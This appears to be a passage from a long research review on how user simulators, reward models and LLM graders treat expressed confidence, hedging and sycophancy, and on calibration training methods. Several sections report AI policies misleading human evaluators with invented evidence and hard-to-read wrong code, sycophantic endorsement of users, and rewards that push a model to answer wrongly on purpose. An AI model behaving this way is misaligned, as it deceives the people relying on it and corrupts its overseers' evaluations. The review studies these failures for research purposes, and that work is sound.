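
### What a reward built on these ratings would miss

Suppose one agent finds a booking at once, while another confidently names the wrong booking twice before finding the right one. A real customer might complain to the second agent, or say nothing and decide not to use it again. If the simulated customer thanks both agents and would happily use either again, both conversations get the same reward. The reward then gives the second agent no incentive to say it is unsure which booking the customer means.

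Developers could instead reward the agent for completing the task, which tau-bench checks by comparing the final database with the expected one. This check doesn't measure the user's experience, and its results often differ from users' own judgements of success. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people rated 71 per cent of the conversations that failed the check as successful, and 33 per cent of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some of these users may have been wrong, since they couldn't see the database. But people's ratings of the experience were almost the same whether or not the agent had passed, so the check can't replace those ratings.

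Simulated satisfaction doesn't track verified success well either. *GAUGE* (2026) found many conversations in which the simulated user was satisfied but the agent had failed, and the problem remained when the researchers replaced the simulator with a model from another company.

### Results that depend on the simulator and the speaker

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, also ran tau-bench with people, but they measured how often the agent succeeded instead of how users rated it. They first changed only the simulator. On the 115 shopping tasks, the agent, GPT-4o, succeeded 67.0 per cent of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9 per cent when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who changed simulators between testing two agents could mistake a difference of this size for progress.

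The researchers then chose 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, based on how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each completed four of them. The agent succeeded with 31 per cent of American participants on tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulated customer, and with 39 per cent on tasks where it had succeeded in 60 per cent of runs.

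Part of the first gap is probably due to chance, because five runs is a small sample. An agent with a true success rate of 20 per cent would fail all five about a third of the time. Chance of this kind doesn't easily explain the second gap, although that gap is based on only three tasks.

The simulator also represented some speakers better than others. Among Americans, simulated success rates differed from real ones by an average of 11.7 points across the difficulty levels for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time with the first group and 39.4 per cent with the second. This difference was greatest among people aged 55 and over (52.1 against 33.4 per cent), but only 22 of the African American Vernacular English speakers were in that age group.

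The comparison between countries covers participants aged 18 to 34.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulated rates |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant. Each group had about 40 people and fewer than 30 conversations at each level of difficulty, so chance alone would produce a gap of several points even with a perfect simulator. The evidence that simulation is worse for speakers of African American Vernacular English is stronger than the evidence for any ranking of the countries. The study can't show whether simulated ratings are more inflated for some groups, because it didn't collect satisfaction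 ratings.

Simple changes to the prompt narrowed the gap for some groups and widened it for others. The simulator used polite expressions in 39 per cent of its messages, about twice as often as people. When Seshadri and colleagues told it to be less polite, the gap shrank by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and 6.2 for Indians, but grew by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer an Indian name and home city reduced the gap for Indians by 7.9 points, but the equivalent change for Kenyans increased theirs by 8.6.

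### Stronger and specially trained simulators

More capable models are not reliably better at simulating users. On the User-Sim Index, OpenAI's models improved from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1, but Google's declined from 74.7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 61.7 for the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. In Huang's results, the newer models Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 increased their pushback when challenged about as much as people did, but they pushed back far too often overall.

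Results conflict on whether models trained specifically to simulate people do so better than other models. The four such models in Zhou and colleagues' study scored between 46.9 and 67.2, below most of the general models. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared six simulators on 351 real sessions in which users had asked agents to build things such as apps and designs, and the only specially trained one, MIMESIS-9B, came last. But *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* reports that trained simulators' ratings of 909 tutoring and writing conversations correlated better with real users' ratings than prompted models' did, at every model size. Meshi and colleagues trained a simulator only on conversations with the helpful shopping assistant, yet its reactions to the unhelpful one were closer to people's than a prompted model's were.

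One possible explanation is that training on human conversations teaches a model how people react, but small models then struggle to follow detailed instructions about the role they should play. For instance, UserLM-8B sometimes opened a tau-bench conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent. Such confusion also makes it risky to treat an assistant's lower success rate as a sign that the simulator is realistic. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes simulators trained on real conversations as exposing assistants' weaknesses that cooperative simulators hide. But Zhou and colleagues attribute the low success rates with their four trained models to the simulators' own confusion.

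Asking a general model to be more difficult is not a reliable alternative. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. It became less polite, as intended, but it expressed doubt roughly twice as often as people did and used even fewer emotional words than before. Its index score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### Real customers and assigned ones

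The participants in both tau-bench studies were playing customers too. A participant paid to act out returning an air purifier loses nothing if the agent fails, and can't decide to keep it. Real customers may be less patient than these participants, so the studies may understate how much simulators differ from real users.

Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, avoided this problem by using 2,790 sales conversations between an AI agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. A language model read part of a conversation and wrote the customer's next message, and another model classified the real and simulated messages. In conversations with customers who never paid, 25 per cent of real messages resisted the sale, compared with 14 per cent of simulated ones. After a sales pitch, simulated customers seemed to be considering the purchase 75 per cent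 of the time, compared with 45 per cent for real customers. A reward based on the simulated replies would therefore overvalue pitching.

Telling the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient brought its average engagement close to that of real customers. Chen argues that this only moved the error from one group to the other. The simulator was now about right when playing non-buyers but too reluctant when playing buyers, because it still couldn't identify which customers should lose interest. But even a perfect simulator would seem somewhat keener than real non-buyers and more reluctant than real buyers, because a customer's real next message contains hints about their eventual decision that nobody could get from the earlier conversation. The improved average is therefore more encouraging than Chen suggests, though it comes from a single service.

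In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four AI models about topics of their choice and rank the models, and then had GPT-4o play each participant. The simulated users' overall scores for the four models correlated 0.98 with the human scores. But simulated users picked the same favourite as the participant they were playing only 32 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69 per cent of the time. Although the models were listed in random order, the simulated users ranked the first one best in 45 per cent of cases and the last one best in 7 per cent.

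Simulated verdicts are thus more useful for comparing models that differ clearly than for judging single conversations. In *GAUGE*, ranking 25 agents by simulated verdicts gave nearly the same order as ranking them by verified success (a rank correlation of 0.93), but the correlation fell to 0.51 among the top 11, which were close in quality. Reinforcement learning requires finer distinctions, because it compares conversations from the same assistant, which usually differ less than conversations from different models.

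## What do reward models and LLM graders teach about confidence?

Most reward models and LLM graders that researchers have tested mark an answer down for expressing doubt, and many often score a correct hedged answer below a wrong direct one. A policy trained on these scores would learn to sound confident.

Most wrong answers from current models sound sure. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7 per cent of their wrong answers and 11.1 per cent of their right ones. Hedging separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.56. Tests of reward models make it plausible that they cause this overconfidence, though these rates alone don't show it.

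### Plain, emphatic and hedged statements

Early evidence came from *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), by researchers who later built the trivia game about relying on an AI agent. They had a public reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, score differently worded replies to questions about capital cities. They also showed 25 people the openings of such replies and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up.

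| Wording | Average reward score | Replies people relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ("The answer is...") | 4.03 | 86.3% |
| Emphatic ("I'm sure it's...") | 0.82 | 89.4% |
| Hedged ("I'm not sure, maybe it's...") | −1.86 | 9.5% |

The reward model ranked hedged replies last, as people did. But it scored emphatic replies far below plain ones, although people relied on the two about equally. Under the usual formula for converting reward scores into preferences, its scores predict that 96 per cent of people would choose the plain reply over the emphatic one, and 99.7 per cent would choose it over the hedged one.

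The preference data used to train the reward model show much weaker biases. Raters disliked hedging, but they did not prefer emphatic text to plain text. Hedges appeared in 5.02 per cent of rejected responses and 4.47 per cent of chosen ones, while emphatic phrases appeared in 2.95 and 2.72 per cent respectively. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged text 9 per cent less often than plain text and 8 per cent less often than emphatic text.

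The reward model thus seems to have turned a slight human preference into a near-certain one. The comparison exaggerates this, because responses in the preference data also differ in content and length, which dilutes the effect of a single phrase. But the phrase's isolated effect is what matters in training, because a policy can delete a hedge and keep everything else.

There is some evidence that preference training makes models sound more confident. Zhou and colleagues found that base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families used more hedges than emphatic phrases, and that the pattern reversed in versions with preference training. The GPT-3 version with only instruction tuning still used more hedges, which suggests that preference training caused the change.

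### Confidence scores on identical responses

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of stated confidence by having reward models score two copies of the same response. One copy included a line such as "Confidence: 9" and the other "Confidence: 2", with a prompt explaining the scale. The models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, whether human raters had originally preferred or rejected the response.

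Leng and colleagues proposed two corrections, neither of which needs an answer key. One retrains the reward model on two copies of each response, one with a high confidence score attached and one with a low score. The retraining raises the reward for the high-confidence copy if raters preferred the response, and for the low-confidence copy if they rejected it.

The other correction leaves the reward model alone. Software removes the stated confidence, obtains the reward *r* for the rest of the response, and compares it with *m*, a running average of recent rewards. With the stated confidence *s* on a scale from 0 to 1, the policy receives

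*r* + 2(*r* − *m*)(*s* − 0.5).

Stating high confidence raises the reward only for responses that the reward model scores above the running average. Suppose that average is 2. A response that scores 3 gets a reward of 3.8 if the policy states 90 per cent confidence and 2.4 if it states 20 per cent. A response that scores 1 gets 0.2 at 90 per cent and 1.6 at 20 per cent.

Both methods produced better-calibrated policies than standard training. On a set of school maths problems, retraining the reward model cut the calibration error of a Llama 3 policy by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73. But both methods treat a response as good if it gets a high score from raters or the reward model. If a wrong answer persuades the raters, the corrected reward trains the policy to state it with high confidence.

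The formula also provides no incentive to state a middling confidence, because the adjustment is linear in *s*. When the expected score is above average, the policy does best by stating complete certainty.

When the correct answers are known, a reward can make it best for a model to state its confidence honestly. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) uses a reward of 2*p* − *p*² for a right answer and −*p*² for a wrong one, where *p* is the stated confidence. If the chance of being right is *q*, the average reward is 2*pq* − *p*², which is highest when *p* equals *q*. After training with this reward, the model stated much lower confidence in its wrong answers.

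Small changes to the formula can undo this. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests a penalty equal to the distance between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Under that rule, a model with a 70 per cent chance of being right loses 0.42 on average by expressing 70 per cent confidence but only 0.30 by expressing 100 per cent, so the penalty encourages overconfidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that some rewards combining accuracy with calibration encourage a model to answer wrongly on purpose, because it can then be perfectly calibrated by reporting low confidence.

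### Reward models in 2026

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five public reward models, including the one then leading RewardBench 2, a standard test of how well reward models pick the better response. They compared "The answer is..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is..." on questions from four datasets. A reward model that is competent at the task, they argue, should rank the four possible replies in this order:

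1. correct and direct
2. correct and hedged
3. wrong and hedged
4. wrong and direct

The models mostly failed at the bottom of the list, where they scored a wrong answer higher when it was direct than when it was hedged. They also often scored a wrong direct answer above a correct hedged one. Hedging the correct answer made them less accurate at picking it over a wrong one, by 22.6 percentage points on average. The table shows this loss for each model, and how often a hedged wrong answer outscored the same answer without a hedge (averaged over the four datasets), before and after a correction.

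| Reward model | Accuracy lost to the hedge, before | After | Hedged wrong answer scores higher, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 points | 0.8 | 5% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 points | 1.8 | 13% | 64% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 points | −1.5 | 5% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 points | 0.5 | 26% | 70% |
| DeBERTa | 9.4 points | −3.6 | 34% | 46% |

DeBERTa, the OpenAssistant model from the 2024 study, was close to guessing on many of these tasks, so it had little accuracy to lose. Its smaller drop therefore doesn't mean that older reward models were less biased against answers that express doubt.

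Rewards must be in the right order for good training, but the sizes of the gaps between them determine when the policy should hedge. Let *a* be the reward the policy loses by hedging when its answer is right, and *b* the reward it gains by hedging when its answer is wrong. If its chance of being right is *q*, it gets more reward by hedging when *q* is below *b*/(*a* + *b*). This threshold is 50 per cent if the two gaps are equal and 20 per cent if *b* is a quarter of *a*. In the uncorrected models *b* is usually negative, so the policy gets more reward by stating its answer directly even when *q* is zero.

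The correction works inside the reward model, which converts a response into a long list of numbers called the hidden state and computes the reward as a weighted sum of them. Fein and colleagues averaged the hidden states of hedged replies, subtracted the average for direct replies with the same content, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction *p* that represents hedging. They then removed the part of each hidden state *h* along *p* by replacing *h* with *h* − (*p*·*h*)*p*.

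For example, suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and the reward is the first minus the second. A direct reply with state (3, 0) scores 3, and a hedged reply with state (3, 2) scores 1. The hedging direction is (0, 1), and removing it from both states leaves each as (3, 0), so both replies score 3.

In this idealised case, the corrected model ignores hedges altogether. The real models still responded to them, mostly sensibly. When a corrected model could identify the right answer without hedges, it preferred the direct version of that answer 56 to 77 per cent of the time, depending on the model and dataset. When it could not identify the right answer, it preferred the hedged version in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1 per cent.

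The same technique was less reliable for explicit labels of low, medium or high confidence. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between the label that earned the most reward and whether the reward model had identified the right answer. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B. But the correlation fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B and from 0.27 to 0.10 for the AllenAI model, probably because the removal also deleted useful information. Removing the directions at half strength avoided the damage, so a developer has to tune the correction for each reward model.

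A newer method, *BiasReducer* (2026), edits the weights of the final sum instead of the hidden states to reduce biases related to confidence, length and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). It can adapt to a new dataset without data on which responses people preferred there. Fein and colleagues did not train a policy to test whether such corrections lead it to hedge in the right places.

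### LLM graders and hedged answers

LLM graders can penalise expressions of doubt even when they are given the correct answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark for measuring this. The researchers added emphatic or hedging phrases to real model answers to trivia and search questions, then asked five graders whether each answer matched a reference answer. The table shows how often the graders accepted correct answers from GPT-4.

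| Grader | Plain | Emphatic | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

The paper concludes that larger models are more robust, but GPT-4o lost 19 points when answers were hedged, while Llama 3 70B lost only 3. GPT-4o also marked more of the wrong answers as wrong when they were hedged (88.6 per cent, against 82.1 per cent without hedging), so it graded hedged answers more harshly in general. It may have treated phrases such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" as refusals to answer.

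Hedging made little difference to people given the same task. Nine annotators in three groups of three judged a sample of 100 answers, and each group saw one version of the wording. Their judgements were right 87.3 per cent of the time for plain or emphatic answers and 87.0 per cent for hedged ones. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the raters' dislike of expressed doubt matters less when they can check the answer.

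The graders' bias was large enough to reverse a comparison between two models. When Llama 3 70B graded responses without a reference answer, GPT-4o won 58.6 per cent of its comparisons with GPT-3.5 Turbo. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's responses, it won only 22.8 per cent. A developer who used this grader to choose between two versions of a model would probably have rejected the one that hedged.

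Newer graders are less sensitive to some irrelevant cues. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested graders including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that the 2026 models hardly changed their verdicts when two answers swapped places. They also tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. These cost far less to run but were more biased. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99 to 42 per cent, and well-calibrated probabilities did not prevent such errors. The tests covered cheerful, sad, angry and fearful tones but not expressed doubt, so they don't show whether the 2026 graders still penalise hedging.

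### Would a perfect copy of human approval be a good reward?

A reward model that predicted human approval perfectly would still reward the wrong answers that people approve of. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested real people's judgements of a model's answers before and after the model's preference training.

One task was to answer a question about a long passage, choosing between two options and arguing for the choice. The other was to write a program. For the reading task, the researchers trained policies against either a general reward model, based on users' preferences between chatbots, or one based on human judgements of similar arguments. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

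The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had the passage and three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. They earned more for correct judgements. The table shows how much more often they approved the policies' output after training, and how often they approved wrong output. The last two columns cover only cases where the output was wrong both before and after training.

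| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong output approved, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The policies' correctness barely improved. Since the approval came from real people, a simulator that copied these evaluators perfectly would also have given the trained policies higher scores. The policies learned more than confident phrasing. On the reading task, they invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

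Researchers dispute how far the result applies to ordinary preference training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) and found that passages were cut so short in training that 86 to 88 per cent of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models never received the passages. The policy therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could score arguments only on how they sounded.

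The critics reran training with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage and using a newer base model that reasoned step by step. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text does not fully explain the original result. They did not repeat the human evaluation.

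Wen and colleagues replied to the critique in a version of it on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They said that many developers truncate text. They also said they had withheld the passage from the reward model because real people lack the time to check long sources. But their own evaluators had the passage, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for.

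The critique weakens the claim that standard training misleads people by default, but not the finding that motivated adults approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers from a policy trained to sound right. It also suggests that the danger arises when the policy can't easily find the answer and the judge can't check it.

People can also approve of an answer because they like what it tells them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, one about real conflicts in their own lives, sycophantic responses made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet participants rated these responses higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.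 A reward based on any of those three measures would favour the sycophantic model.

Reward models are already biased towards agreeing with users. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the user's answer 24 to 63 per cent of the time. Removing a single direction had worked for hedging, but it could not reduce this bias without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems.

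### Approval, acceptance and appropriate reliance

A developer can reward a policy for any of three human responses to an answer. Approval is how much people like it, acceptance is whether they believe it or act on it, and appropriate reliance is whether they accept it only when it is right. In an example with invented numbers, a policy answers the trivia question about the Michelle Pfeiffer film with *I'm Your Woman*, which is wrong. One hundred people who don't know the correct answer read a confident version, and another hundred read a hedged one.

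| Target | Confident wrong answer | Hedged wrong answer | Version with the higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval (average rating out of 7) | 5.5 | 4.5 | Confident |
| Acceptance (readers who believe it) | 80 | 40 | Confident |
| Appropriate reliance (readers who rightly reject it) | 20 | 60 | Hedged |

Only the third target rewards the warning. If the answer had been right, it would have rewarded the confident version instead, because that version would have led 80 readers to the correct decision and the hedged one only 40. With these numbers, the policy does best by hedging when its chance of being right is below 50 per cent. If accepting a wrong answer does three times as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the threshold rises to 75 per cent.

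Some evidence supports treating confident errors as especially harmful. In another part of their 2024 study, Zhou and colleagues had people play 50 rounds with an agent and told them after each round whether their decision had been right. In the first 20 rounds, the agent was confidently wrong five times for one group and hedged five correct answers for another. Once the agent's wording had become reliable, people who had seen the confident errors made the right decision 86 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for those who had seen the hedged answers. Each group had only 25 people, but the early confident errors seem to have done more lasting damage than the early hedging.

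In this example, the same version gets more approval and more acceptance, but the two can differ. The OpenAssistant reward model, which stands in for approval, scored emphatic wording far below plain wording, while people relied on both about equally. Approval can also conflict with appropriate reliance. In Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, first-person expressions of doubt improved people's answers but made them less willing to use the system.

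### Asking people after they learn the truth

Developers could wait to ask people for their preferences until those people know whether the answer was right. Someone who knows that the answer *I'm Your Woman* is wrong would probably not rate the confident version 5.5 out of 7. Approval would then match appropriate reliance much more closely.

Several results support this. The annotators in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* had the reference answer and showed almost no bias against hedges. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, people who had learned that the assistant was repeatedly wrong still often adopted its next answer, but said they were unlikely to follow its advice in real life. Their informed opinion would have been a better training signal than their behaviour. Wen and colleagues also trained policies by rewarding actual correctness. Those policies became more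 accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

The most direct test is *RLHS* (Liang et al., 2025), which showed evaluators a simulated account of what would happen if the user followed the advice, and only then asked for feedback. AI systems played the evaluators during training. In tests with real people, the resulting policies helped users achieve their goals more often than policies trained on immediate feedback, and earned higher satisfaction ratings. However, the method depends on the simulated consequences being realistic, so the simulation needs to be validated instead.

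In EMBER, GPT-4o had the reference answers and still rejected many correct answers that were hedged. A developer therefore can't assume that an LLM grader with an answer key will treat doubt as informed people do. The size of ratings given in hindsight also matters. If people punish every wrong answer equally, however confidently it was worded, the policy gains nothing by warning them that it may be wrong.

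Many answers also have no outcome that people can learn in time. A user may not find out for months, if ever, whether a summary left out something important. In a quarrel like those in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, there may be no agreed answer about who was right, and a user who was told they were right may go on believing it.

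## Does training against a simulated listener help real listeners?

Training a model against a simulated listener has helped real listeners in the few experiments that have tested it. People accepted far fewer wrong answers from one model trained this way, and their confidence in another model's answers more closely matched how often those answers were right. But the evidence is weaker than these results suggest, because few people took part, the researchers had selected them partly for reacting to the text as expected, and most of the confidence statements in the larger test were plain percentages.

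### How LACIE builds its training pairs

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues designed LACIE, the trivia method with the hidden answers, to make a model account for how a listener will interpret its answer. Their prompt asked the model to answer each question in one or two sentences that reflected how confident it was and why.

The researchers hid the answers from the simulated listener because telling it to ignore its own knowledge had not been enough. When the same model played both speaker and listener, the listener accepted most responses, probably because it would have given the same answers. Deleting the exact answer still leaves other clues, such as a description of the plot in a response that names the wrong film.

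Every experiment used Mistral-7B as the listener. The acceptance threshold was the median of its probabilities, so about half of the training responses counted as accepted, regardless of what share human listeners would have accepted.

The ranking of outcomes, with false accepts at the bottom and rejected correct answers just above them, allows five kinds of pair. The researchers kept 2,757 of each, the number available for the rarest kind. Four kinds train the model in obvious preferences, such as for a hesitant wrong answer over a confident wrong one. The fifth trains it to prefer a wrong answer to a right one when both sound hesitant, because the listener is correct to reject the wrong one. This did no visible damage. Mistral-7B's accuracy on the questions it answered was 59 per cent before training and 60 per cent after.

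The trained model still couldn't name the Michelle Pfeiffer film that the Coolio song had boosted. It now replied, "I think it was a Batman movie. But I'm not too sure."

### Five annotators

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested the method on people with 100 trivia questions, half of which the untrained Mistral-7B had answered correctly. Five annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk read answers from before and after training, presented as a teammate's in a trivia game, and accepted or rejected each one. Unlike the simulated listener, the annotators saw the whole answer. The researchers excluded questions that the annotators said they could answer themselves, which left 79 answers from the untrained model and 78 from the trained one.

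| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right answers rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong answers accepted (false accepts) | 32 | 17 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 10 | 24 |

False accepts fell by a statistically significant 47 per cent, and people accepted almost as many right answers as before. People accepted 76 per cent of wrong answers before training and 41 per cent after.

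The test does not isolate the effect of training with a simulated listener. The researchers also trained a version of the model on correctness alone, without a listener, but didn't show its answers to people. When the simulated listener was the judge, LACIE beat correctness training by an average of 0.13 in AUROC across three base models, but it is unknown whether people would have noticed a difference.

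Some of the improvement may also come from refusals. In the automatic tests, the trained Mistral-7B declined to answer 25 per cent of questions, up from under 1 per cent before training, although no training example contained a refusal. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues don't report how many of the 78 answers were refusals. If many were, false accepts fell partly because the model answered fewer questions, not only because it worded its doubts better. Refusing also loses some correct answers, since the untrained model had been right on a third of the questions that the trained one declined.

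The annotators probably resembled the simulated listener more than most readers would. To qualify, they had to make the expected decision on four practice answers, two confident and two clearly hesitant. Similar items served as attention checks, and anyone who failed one was excluded. This is a sensible way to screen out careless workers, but it also screens out people who pay little attention to tone, as some users of a deployed system will.

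The game's scoring also encouraged caution. A right decision earned one point, accepting a wrong answer lost one point, and rejecting a right answer lost half a point. To get the highest score, a player should accept an answer only if it has at least a 57 per cent chance of being right. The scores didn't affect anyone's pay, but the instructions gave annotators the same priorities as the training method.

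### A loss that people did not show

Recall is the share of right answers that a listener accepts, and precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. The table compares how LACIE changed both measures for the same model, Mistral-7B.

| Listener | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| People | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

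The simulated listener predicted the benefit well but greatly overestimated the drawback. A developer who had only the simulated results might have concluded that the trained model was too cautious to be useful.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues attribute much of the fall in recall with the simulated listener to refusals, which they count against recall. The simulated listener may also be stricter than people about mildly hedged answers. Chance could account for some of the difference, because the human recall figures rest on only 37 right answers per model, too few to rule out a real fall of about 10 points. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that people accept as many right answers with LACIE as without it.

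LACIE also had effects beyond the trivia questions used in training. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, other language models classified 27 per cent of the untrained model's answers as truthful, compared with 39 per cent after correctness training and 55 per cent after LACIE. The share classified as informative fell from 99 to 90 per cent with LACIE, as one would expect when more of the answers are "I don't know".

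A reward based on acceptance doesn't measure whether an answer is pleasant to read. When asked what month Pearl Harbor was attacked, the trained model answered December, stated 100 per cent confidence and gave the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that people might find such a teammate annoying.

### Rewarding what a reader comes to believe

In LACIE, the listener either accepts or rejects one short answer. But a paragraph can help a reader with many questions, each with several possible answers. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore bases its reward on the probabilities that a reader would form after reading a paragraph.

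Their method starts with a question *x* that has a known answer *y*, such as which classic book has a boy hiding in a ship's apple barrel. The policy receives a broader request to write a paragraph about the topic, not *x* itself, and produces the text *z*. A reader then uses only *z* to assign a probability to each possible answer to *x*. These probabilities are the reader's forecast, *f*(*x*, *z*).

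The trained model's paragraph on this topic gave *Treasure Island* a 75 per cent chance, *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* 15 per cent, *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* 5 per cent and any other book 5 per cent. A reader who believes the paragraph will assign the same probabilities. The reward is log *f*(*x*, *z*)*y*, the natural logarithm of the probability that the reader gives to the correct answer. The correct answer is *Treasure Island*, so the reward is log 0.75, or −0.29. If it had been *Tom Sawyer*, the reward would have been log 0.05, or −3.0. The highest possible reward is zero, which occurs when the reader is certain of the correct answer.

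This reward is a proper scoring rule, which means its average is highest when the forecast equals the true probabilities. Suppose there are two possible answers, A and B, and A has a 70 per cent chance of being right.

| Reader's probability for A | Reward if A is right | Reward if B is right | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 70% | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| 90% | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |

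A policy that makes A sound 90 per cent likely scores a little higher when A is right but loses much more when A is wrong. Making A sound 50 per cent likely also lowers the average score. The policy does best with wording that leaves the reader 70 per cent sure of A, whether it uses a percentage, a hedge or a list of alternatives.

### The surrogate reader

Before any reinforcement learning, Band and colleagues taught their policy, Llama 2 7B, to express confidence. They had the untrained model write eight paragraphs in response to each request. Claude 2 then merged them into a summary whose confidence statements reflected how often each claim appeared. If six of the eight paragraphs named *Treasure Island*, the summary could give it a 75 per cent chance. They then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 requests paired with these summaries.

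Reinforcement learning needed a reader for every new paragraph. People would have been far too slow, and calling Claude each time was expensive, so Band and colleagues had Claude forecast answers from a set of paragraphs and trained two smaller models to imitate it. One lists the possible answers in a paragraph, and the other gives each answer a probability. Together they form the surrogate reader, which supplied the reward during training. The policy therefore learned from an imitation of Claude, which was itself a substitute for a human reader.

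The surrogate gives each answer its probability separately, so the probabilities need not add up to 1. A policy could exploit this by writing a paragraph that makes several answers sound nearly certain. To prevent this, the researchers subtracted from the reward five times the difference between the total and 1. If a paragraph led the surrogate to give each of two answers a probability of 0.9, the total would be 1.8 and the penalty 4, far more than the policy could gain by making both sound likely.

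### What people made of the paragraphs

Band and colleagues then asked crowdworkers to read paragraphs that three models wrote about each of 1,008 trivia questions. The first model was trained to be factually accurate but not to express confidence, the second was fine-tuned on the summaries, and the third was both fine-tuned on the summaries and trained with the surrogate reader. The crowdworkers reported how probable their top answer seemed from the text and whether it matched the correct one. The table compares the crowdworkers' calibration error with that of Claude, which read paragraphs about more than 11,000 questions.

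| Model | Claude's calibration error | People's calibration error | Accuracy with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for factual accuracy | 0.367 | 0.404 | 59.6% |
| Fine-tuned on summaries | 0.166 | 0.163 | 57.4% |
| Also trained with the surrogate reader | 0.108 | 0.116 | 60.1% |

Claude predicted the order of the models and the approximate size of the errors. This is among the closest matches between simulated and real listeners in any study of confidence, but several features of the test made a close match likely.

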